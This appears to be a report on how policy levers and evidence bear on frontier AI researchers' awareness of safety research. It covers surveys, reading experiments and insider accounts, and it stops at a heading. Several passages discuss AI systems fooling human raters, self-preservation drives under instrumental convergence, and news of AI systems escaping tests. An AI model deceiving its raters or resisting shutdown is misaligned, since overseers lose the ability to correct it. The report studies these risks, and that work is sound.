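# Keeping frontier AI research groups aware of AI safety work: the policy levers and the evidence for them

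## What it means for a research group to be aware of safety work

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It ranges from mathematical theory to experiments on trained systems, and researchers publish much of it. A published method prevents harm only if the people who train AI systems apply it. Frontier developers are the organisations that train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. The people who train those systems have to divide their attention between safety and other priorities.

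Universities set the content of degrees, funders pay for fellowships, conferences decide what authors must disclose, companies decide who has to approve a release, and legislatures can make tests compulsory. Each of these is a lever, meaning something an institution can change to alter what researchers know or do. Comparing levers requires some idea of what they should change, and "awareness" is too loose a term for that because it covers both a researcher who once sat through a talk on safety and one who redesigned a training run because of safety research.

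### What counts as safety research

Definitions of AI safety vary in breadth. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, covers only risks comparable to human extinction or worse. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) includes anything that would help AI stay "robust and beneficial". The definition above falls between these two, since it covers harm well short of extinction but not every question about whether AI benefits society.

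- Alignment research tries to make an AI system behave according to the values of a chosen person or institution, or of humanity as a whole.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too fast or too difficult for people to check directly.
- Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, which learns from data and offers no readable account of how it reaches its answers.
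- Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a system could do serious damage, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.
- Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal.

Alignment is hard partly because developers normally build AI systems to optimise a fixed objective. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that, outside the laboratory, people struggle to specify an objective completely and correctly. Burden et al. give the example of a general-purpose assistant that learns from human ratings. The developer wants helpful answers, but the training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, so a sufficiently capable system could score higher by fooling the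 raters than by helping them.

Instrumental convergence is a disputed claim about AI systems. Burden et al. report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that even if most possible designs share some property, the designs people choose may lack it. For example, most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet engineers build planes with all of them closed. Burden et al. still think the danger is plausible. The dispute matters for any measure of awareness because a researcher can know this literature thoroughly and still reject part of it.

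### Whose awareness matters

Private companies lead AI research and development, as Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum note in a paper on corporate governance, which Schuett summarised for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The first audience for safety research is therefore the technical staff and leaders of frontier developers.

Technical staff and leaders control different things. Technical staff choose training data, objectives and tests, and they are well placed to notice problems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that employees can do much to identify unsafe practices. Leaders decide how much time and computing power safety work gets, and whether a worrying result delays a release. An engineer who takes a risk seriously may have no say over the schedule, while a chief executive may be unable to tell a rigorous test from a weak one, even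 if they take the risk seriously too.

Two further audiences matter because the leading companies and their staff change over time. The first is students, who will fill posts at these companies within a few years and whom a university can reach before they pick up an employer's habits. The second is groups that may reach the frontier later, including smaller companies and developers in other countries. These groups can copy the leaders' training methods without hiring similar safety staff. Cihon, Schuett and Baum identify nine types of actor, inside and outside a company, who can improve how it governs AI, and they expect that in many cases the best results will come from several types working together.

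### How the question arose

Safety research began outside the groups that were building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the safety problems such a system would pose, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Burden et al. describe the work of this period as mostly theoretical, with researchers treating AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value and asking what could go wrong. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience just as neural networks began producing striking results.

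Many AI researchers had encountered the ideas by then and disliked them. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes a field that rewarded intellectual merit and regarded AI's effects on society as other people's responsibility. Long-term AI looked speculative and untestable, so it fell outside normal science. Baum quotes Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, on colleagues' fear that work on advanced future AI would "risk losing our respectability". He also cites Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum based this account on reading, observation and conversation, not a survey, so it is better evidence of what the objections were than of how many researchers held them.

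Between 2015 and 2017, people on both sides tried to close the gap. An open letter of January 2015 called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial intelligence* gives the lack of effort on controlling complex, adaptive systems as one of the main reasons for the letter, and calls for separate research communities to talk to each other more. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described unintended harms from AI as technical problems in near-term systems. Baum reports Amodei as saying that the paper won praise both from people worried about present-day AI and from people worried about the distant future. The first of the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference, states that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence" and not undirected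 intelligence (Conn 2017, *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*).

Meanwhile, neural networks drew talent and money into AI, some of it from people who cared about safety, and technology companies began to study alignment alongside capability. OpenAI, for example, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments where an AI system must navigate without hitting hazards. The safety field stayed small, and Burden et al. put the number of people working on existential safety at only hundreds in 2023.

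In 2005 it was reasonable to ask whether anyone building AI had come across safety research at all. Now that the leading developers have their own safety teams, most of their other researchers have presumably heard of it. It is much less clear whether the people who design training runs can explain a colleague's finding, whether they think it applies to their own system, and whether a bad test result changes any plan. A safety team can publish excellent papers without changing how the group beside it trains the next model. For students and newcomers, it is still reasonable to ask whether they have heard of the research.

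### Four stages of awareness

Awareness can be split into four stages: exposure, understanding, acceptance and use. A researcher who trains an assistant on human ratings reaches exposure when she comes across a paper on systems that learn to fool their raters. She understands the problem when she can explain why the training might reward that behaviour. Acceptance means that she thinks the problem matters, including for her own system. Use means that she acts on it at work, perhaps by adding a test in which experts check answers that ordinary raters approved.

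An invented example shows how the stages combine. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers. Of these 40% are exposed to a piece of safety research, half of the exposed understand it, half of those who understand it accept it, and 20% of those who accept it change their practice. The number at the end is

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 20.

The table compares that starting point with two possible improvements.

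| Stage | Starting point | Exposure doubled to 80% | Last rate raised to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Understanding | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Acceptance | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Use | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have more room to rise than others. Exposure starts at 40%, so even a perfect publicity campaign could raise the final number only 2.5-fold, to 50 people. The last rate starts at 20%, so raising it could in principle increase the final number fivefold, to 100. This calculation ignores how hard each rate is to raise. Tripling the share of convinced researchers who act may be far harder than getting another 400 people to read a paper.

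The calculation assumes that changing one rate leaves the others unchanged, so that newly exposed people pass through the later stages at the same rates as everyone else. That is doubtful, because the people who have already met safety research may have sought it out. If only a quarter of the newcomers who understand the work accept it, instead of half, the second 400 people add 10 users instead of 20, and doubling exposure yields 30 in total. The calculation could also underestimate the effect of more exposure, since a researcher may act more readily when everyone in the team knows the same result. Counting users also gives each person equal weight, though one of the 20 might run the whole training programme.

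The step from acceptance to use is especially doubtful, because endorsing safety work takes little effort. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) cites a count of at least 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them issued from 2016 onwards. Principles do not turn into practice on their own, and *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) attributes the gap to the lack of a governance structure between the two. The documents show how much agreement a field can put in writing, but they concern AI ethics in general, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research.

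People can also skip a stage and reach use without acceptance. For example, a researcher who thinks a dangerous-capability test is a waste of time will still run it if her company orders every team to do so.

### Baum's case for changing what developers want

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) examines whether that shortcut works. Baum separates the technical challenge of inventing safe and beneficial designs from the social challenge of getting developers to choose them, and his paper deals with the social one. He found little earlier research on it in AI, so he borrowed examples from better-studied areas such as environmental protection.

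An extrinsic measure makes developers act safely whether or not they want to. It can be a constraint, which requires or forbids certain designs, or an incentive, which makes some designs more attractive than others. Both usually rest on the premise that developers would not choose the safe design unprompted, so somebody has to check compliance and punish violations. An intrinsic measure makes developers want to act safely. Baum thought that earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

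Baum's main argument is that rules provoke reactions in the people they bind, and that these reactions can decide whether the rules succeed. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their animals generally work, even though the authorities rarely enforce them, because owners respond well to them. A rule that people resent needs much more enforcement and may even backfire. Baum's example is a US constitutional amendment against flag burning, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning by turning the act into a protest against censorship. Incentives can also fail. He notes that American environmentalists favoured pollution taxes partly to appease industry, but industry largely managed to avoid the taxes too. Penalties after the event are also of little use for the most dangerous AI systems, because no fine could make up for a catastrophe and nobody might survive to collect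 it.

From this he concludes that anyone who wants to promote beneficial AI has to study the social psychology of AI researchers. He lists several intrinsic measures:

- Social norms can lead researchers to regard beneficial AI as something they ought to pursue.
- Respected messengers can deliver the case, so that developers are more likely to listen.
- Framing can present beneficial AI in terms that developers find appealing.
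- Stigma can attach to AI that is not beneficial.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits the second and third of these descriptions because it was written by working machine-learning researchers and covers near-term engineering problems.

Baum developed the point about norms in his 2018 paper, arguing that persuading researchers together will often work better than persuading them one at a time. He took up Stuart Russell's hope that care for the consequences of AI would become part of "how practitioners define what they do". He advised starting with harms that AI researchers already found credible, such as discrimination or unsafe self-driving cars. Because norms last, he argued, a field that learned to care about present systems would still care when more powerful ones arrived, and some of its members would come to worry about the long term sooner. The step from present harms to long-term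 ones is the weakest part of his argument. A group can work conscientiously on discrimination for years and never test a model for dangerous capabilities, and Baum does not estimate how many people move from one concern to the other.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also raises the possibility that a shared culture of beneficial AI could protect rigid or biased norms and shut out dissent. Stigma seems especially risky because Baum observed that some researchers resented the mere mention of long-term AI, and condemnation from outsiders could easily deepen that resentment.

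Baum's two examples are also weaker evidence than his argument needs. The flag-burning case is a prediction, not an observed effect. The dog owner acts where neighbours can see, whereas a developer decides on a training run in private. When outsiders cannot see a violation, private conviction matters more, which supports Baum, but a rule without inspection is also easier to ignore, which supports enforcement. An inspector would then depend heavily on employees willing to point out problems, and those employees have usually reached acceptance.

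Competition is a harder problem for Baum. A team that sincerely wants to spend three more months on tests may work for a company that fears losing its lead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) includes both social incentives, such as praise and criticism, and economic ones among the ways to raise safety standards, and argues that penalties could sharply reduce the temptation for some developers to defect from a shared standard. More recently, *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) calls for researchers to agree on ethical norms, use the products of developers who keep them and draw attention to those developers. Baum would class a social penalty as extrinsic, though he allows that it can help a norm to form. His claim still holds in a limited form. Good motives will not free a company from competitive pressure, but a rule that slows every company equally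 will achieve more if the people who carry it out think it worth having. Only surveys and experiments could settle how AI researchers actually respond to norms, messengers and framing.

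## What AI researchers know about safety research and what changes their minds

Most surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts and opinions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether safety deserves more effort. The answers measure acceptance, but not whether respondents have encountered safety research or could explain it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also asked about knowledge. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey is small, but it covers knowledge and belief together and includes an experiment.

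### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 answers. Most of the recipients were authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The rest were around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded the study. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from ERA:AI.

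Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts: the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed). The five possible ratings were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". Field reports the figures in the outer columns of this table, and the middle column is the remainder.

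| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. At least 37% had therefore heard of the concept, and the figure is higher if some of the 63% recognised the name.

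This difference affects which policy lever to choose. If the abstract is right, nearly four in five researchers have never heard of the idea, and publicity looks like the remedy. But the figures in the body are also consistent with most researchers having heard of the idea and few having studied it, in which case publicity would do little.

Field also asked about four ordinary machine-learning concepts. Everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Developers train almost every neural network in roughly this way, so many of those 43% must use the method regularly without knowing its name.

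Researchers may know safety ideas without knowing their names. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, yet only 37% claimed even a little knowledge of the term. A vocabulary test like Field's probably understates how many researchers have encountered the ideas. It could also overstate how many understand them, because respondents rated their own knowledge.

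*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021), an earlier and larger survey, had more encouraging results. Its 524 machine-learning researchers reported moderate familiarity with AI safety on average. But Zhang and colleagues had described safety broadly, as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who had made an image classifier work on blurred photographs could honestly claim to know the subject. The two surveys are compatible, because many researchers could be familiar with safety in this sense without knowing the particular ideas on Field's list.

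### What researchers believe about the risks

Field based the belief questions on objections that researchers had raised. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparably final), and asked for their reactions. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, extracted the main objections with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and turned the nine most prominent into agree-or-disagree statements. The table shows average responses to seven of these statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

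| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
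| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researcher group probably had only 7 people and the industry group only 14, because every average for the first is a multiple of 1/7 and every average for the second is a multiple of 1/14. Fourteen people from unnamed companies cannot represent frontier developers, but they did reject the complaint about wasted time more firmly than the academics did.

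The 77% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because people can evidently agree that "researchers should be concerned" without committing to much. Since 43% also called the risks overstated, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can coherently hold both views, for instance by thinking that a 1% risk deserves attention and that the press treats it as 50%.

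Many of Field's respondents also accepted that safety matters without knowing the research well. People often seem to accept the general claim that AI could be dangerous before they understand the research, which is the reverse of the order the four stages suggest. An engineer who accepts that claim still has to understand specific findings to know which test to run.

Larger surveys confirm that the general concern is widespread. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the median estimates for the first two rounds. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, which dates from December 2024, but its results weren't published until September 2026.

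| Round | Respondents | Median probability of extinction or a comparably bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

These figures come from differently worded questions. The estimates for 2016 and 2022 concern a long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", while those for 2023 and 2024 concern extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so the last two rows are the safest to compare.

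Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Among those who answered the questions on extinction, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The average was 18%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

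In the same round, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. In 2016, Grace and colleagues had found that 47% favoured giving safety higher priority, and Zhang and colleagues found 68%. The surveys defined safety differently and drew on different people, so the small rise from 68% to 72% could easily be noise, though the larger rise since 2016 is less likely to be.

Researchers can want more safety research without wanting slower development. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one, and that the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

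There are signs of a further shift since then, though the evidence is weak. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in early October 2026, and almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half supported slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same poll. With 103 people, sampling error alone is nearly 10 points either way, and the poll followed months of news about AI systems breaking out of tests.

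#### How the question shapes the answer

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. In the latest AI Impacts survey, for example, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

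Estimates of extinction risk seem steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that the 2023 survey had four versions of the question, three with a median answer of 5% and one with 10%. However, all four versions mentioned extinction. Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a broadly similar question. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open-ended.

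These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% when asked and still spend the working week worrying about something else. The open-ended question may be the better measure of awareness, since engineers aren't prompted to think about extinction each time they design a training run.

Researchers' concerns follow a similar order. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern. 77% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Following Baum's advice to begin with harms that researchers already find credible would therefore mean beginning with misinformation, which is far removed from the study of how training shapes an AI system's goals.

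The results of all these surveys also depend on who replies. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This rules out some distortions, but because the check compared groups, it cannot show whether the more worried members of each group were more likely to respond.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

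Field found that people's beliefs about AI clustered into two views. Those who held the "AI as controllable tool" view expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own, and tended to think that the risks are overstated and that operators can simply switch off a misbehaving system. Those who held the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. This second group tended to be more cautious and to know more about safety concepts than the first, which tended to want AGI sooner.

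Field inferred these bundles from correlations between answers, linking two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The same correlations could appear if most respondents were somewhere in the middle, leaning one way or the other, so they do not show that respondents fall into two camps.

Field's central claim is that the bundles are linked to knowledge. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (R = −0.23). Correlations range from −1 to 1, and squaring this one shows that the two answers share about 5% of their variation. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, so the real relationship could be moderate or close to zero.

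A second comparison looks more striking but rests on few people. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of everyone else. That group was 23% of the sample, or 20 to 26 people depending on how many answered, so 15% of it is three or four people. If two more of them had agreed, the figure would have been about a quarter.

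Safety researchers explain part of this gap. The seven of them averaged 1.29 on the statement, so none can have agreed with it. If all seven also knew scalable oversight, excluding them leaves 13 or 19 people who knew the concept, of whom 3 or 4, respectively, agreed. The share who agreed rises from 15% to between 21% and 23%, and the difference from the rest shrinks from 26 points to between 18 and 20. That difference is still sizeable, but it is now based on fewer than 20 people who knew the concept.

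Field suggests from these patterns that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. If that is right, teaching people the literature should reduce scepticism. But several other processes would produce the same correlations.

The simplest explanation is that concern about AI leads researchers to learn about safety. A doctoral student who starts to worry will look for papers on the subject, while a colleague who thinks it is nonsense has no reason to read them. If so, a course on instrumental convergence would attract people who are already worried and teach them the terminology, and its organisers could mistake this selection effect for success.

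Some trait could also lead people both to read about AI safety and to find its arguments persuasive, even if the reading itself changes nothing. Field draws on the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts two ways of thinking about AI risk. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and accept thought experiments, even ones no present system could act out. Someone who enjoys thought experiments is more likely to read about instrumental convergence and more likely to find it persuasive.

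Recruiting by email could also have created some of the correlation. Researchers who know the safety arguments and reject them may have been less likely to answer a survey about AI safety than those who accept them, which would have left too few informed sceptics in the sample. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

Field's data give a reason to doubt the causal reading. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that worry about AI comes from ignorance of how AI works. Few people who accept the causal reading would accept that argument, though both rest on the same kind of evidence from the same people.

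The written answers also include disagreement that does not look like ignorance. One respondent thought neural networks could never lead to AGI. Another argued that the real danger comes from harms that accumulate slowly, such as inequality or the loss of a shared picture of the world. Lessons on safety vocabulary would not resolve either disagreement. The first respondent would need evidence about what neural networks can do, and the second is worried about a different kind of catastrophe.

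Knowledge may still have an effect, but a survey taken at one moment cannot measure it. To measure it, somebody has to give researchers new information and see what happens.

### Experiments with readings

Field tried this in the same survey. After rating the nine statements, each respondent received one of four short readings at random and then rated the statements again.

- Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* is a summary of the alignment problem by the author of a leading AI textbook.
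- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is a well-known warning about technology in general, mostly about technologies other than AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid scenario of rapid progress in the near future.
- A news article by Will Knight in *WIRED*, about a way to block malicious uses of AI, served as the baseline because it avoids AGI and existential risk.

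After the readings, respondents were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but neither change was statistically significant. Even sharply contrasting texts produced similar responses. Respondents rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. In written comments, some readers complained about naive extrapolation from trend lines, and one saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

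The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation of the small shifts as a sign that the two worldviews are hard to move. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Given how widely the answers varied, a simple comparison of two texts would reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the detectable difference falls to about 0.6 of a point. Academics and safety researchers stood 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, so a reading that took less than five minutes would have had to close about a third of that gap for the experiment to detect the effect reliably.

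Few single texts can do that in any subject. The result rules out a large immediate effect from a short reading. A small effect would still be useful if a department or company could cheaply give the reading to thousands of people, but this study was too small to detect one.

Gates and Collin Burns had earlier run a pilot study on which texts machine-learning researchers like. They drew authors at random from three major 2021 conferences and gave the same eight pieces to about 28 of them. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

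Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* ranked highest. A talk by Gates about the 2022 interviews tied for second with an essay by the language-processing researcher Sam Bowman. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* and a piece by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman ranked in the middle. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked lower, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, participants asked for pieces written by AI researchers and for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on extinction or fear.

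Gates and Burns concluded that the field needs more short technical introductions written by machine-learning researchers for their peers. This fits Baum's idea that developers listen when the messenger is respected and the framing suits them. The pilot cannot separate the effects of messenger and framing, though, because messenger, style and message all varied together. Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher who writes technically and says little about extinction, while Carlsmith is a philosopher who argues philosophically and discusses extinction directly. Any one of these differences could explain their places in the ranking.

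The procedure may also have biased the responses. Every participant saw the pieces in the same order, so earlier ones may have affected how they judged later ones. Participants could also easily guess that the organisers supported safety work, and one of the eight pieces was by Gates, who had not yet paid them. Gates did not think this had made them polite, since they criticised freely in their comments.

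#### Whether the best-liked texts change anything

Commenters on the pilot pointed out that some texts might have ranked higher because they avoided the subject. Steinhardt's series makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue for the risk directly. Researchers may have objected to the conclusion itself, in which case better presentation would not help. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and what its basic arguments are.

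Liking a text is not one of the four stages of awareness. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers like a gentle essay and 2 of them later change how they test their systems, while 30 of 100 like a blunt essay and 5 change their tests. The gentle essay would get higher ratings on every measure that Gates and Burns collected, but the blunt one would lead to more than twice as much use. The pilot had no question about changed minds, so its results don't show whether this happens with real essays.

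Other commenters defended the gentle approach, arguing that a researcher who starts to think about how systems change as they grow might reach the harder questions on their own, or be more open to them some months later. That is plausible, but nobody followed the participants long enough to find out.

Gates's own talk complicates the supposed trade-off, because it ranked near the top even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk for 48 minutes and its speaker was not an AI researcher. It may have helped that the talk reported what other AI researchers had said about the arguments, including their objections. Researchers may accept a discussion of extinction more readily when it starts from their own doubts.

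One commenter raised a different worry, that people who choose arguments for their persuasiveness could promote a false claim as effectively as a true one. Others replied that it is fair to adapt the tone, length and starting point to the audience, as long as every statement is true. This matters in practice because AI researchers are well placed to notice when someone has left out inconvenient facts. If they learn that a mild introduction was meant to lead them to a conclusion it never mentioned, they may trust the next one less.

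A better experiment would test the effects of the messenger and the message separately. Researchers could read the same text under different names, as another commenter proposed, or two versions by the same author, only one of which mentions extinction. Gates agreed that status probably matters but doubted there would be enough time, money and access to researchers to test it. Such a study would also need to ask participants months later what they had done differently at work.

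### A live talk and its audience

People may respond differently to a speaker who answers questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

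About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Most respondents (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most often. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, for instance that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values more easily than earlier kinds of AI. The experts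 may also have already heard the arguments, but ten people, only two of whom changed their estimate, are too few to tell.

The study has no control group, and one of its authors was the speaker. Attendees answered the same questions twice within little more than an hour, before and after he argued for high estimates, so some may have changed their answers to please him. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate before the talk ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

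Even so, the Harvard results are another reason to doubt that the correlation Field found between greater knowledge and greater concern holds generally. Before the talk, people who knew more about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterward, those with more prior knowledge gave lower estimates than the newcomers, who had raised theirs. The relationship seems to depend on who is asked and what they have just heard.

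If the pattern among newcomers holds for technical audiences, introductory talks will have the most influence on students and engineers arriving from other fields, and the least on experienced staff at frontier developers, who have presumably heard the arguments many times. Changing the minds of those staff would probably take new evidence, such as a test result from a system they trained.

### The missing evidence on frontier developers

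The surveys provide the least evidence about staff at frontier AI companies, whose views matter most. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest AI Impacts survey think it probably under-represents these staff, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences and journals from which the survey drew its addresses. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what staff at frontier companies know or believe about safety research.

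Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is a far higher proportion than the 21% who knew instrumental convergence well in the earlier survey. The two studies asked different people different questions, but the results fit the idea that researchers take a risk more seriously when they can see it in their own work. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Outsiders could not check those systems, so much would depend on what the staff understood.

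Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and has released 12 of the interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their estimates of the chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders take the danger very seriously, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

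Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and resigned in September 2026 in protest at the pace of development. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In his view, people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first".

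This account comes from one man who had just left in anger, and colleagues might describe both companies differently. But he worked on training, outside the safety teams that dominate the Palisade interviews, and he describes a different problem at each company. If he is right about OpenAI, many of its staff have not fully accepted the argument about the risks, and better teaching or a more persuasive colleague might help. More teaching would change very little at Anthropic if, as he says, its staff already accept the argument but competition keeps them from acting on it.

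## How AI safety is taught in computer science degrees

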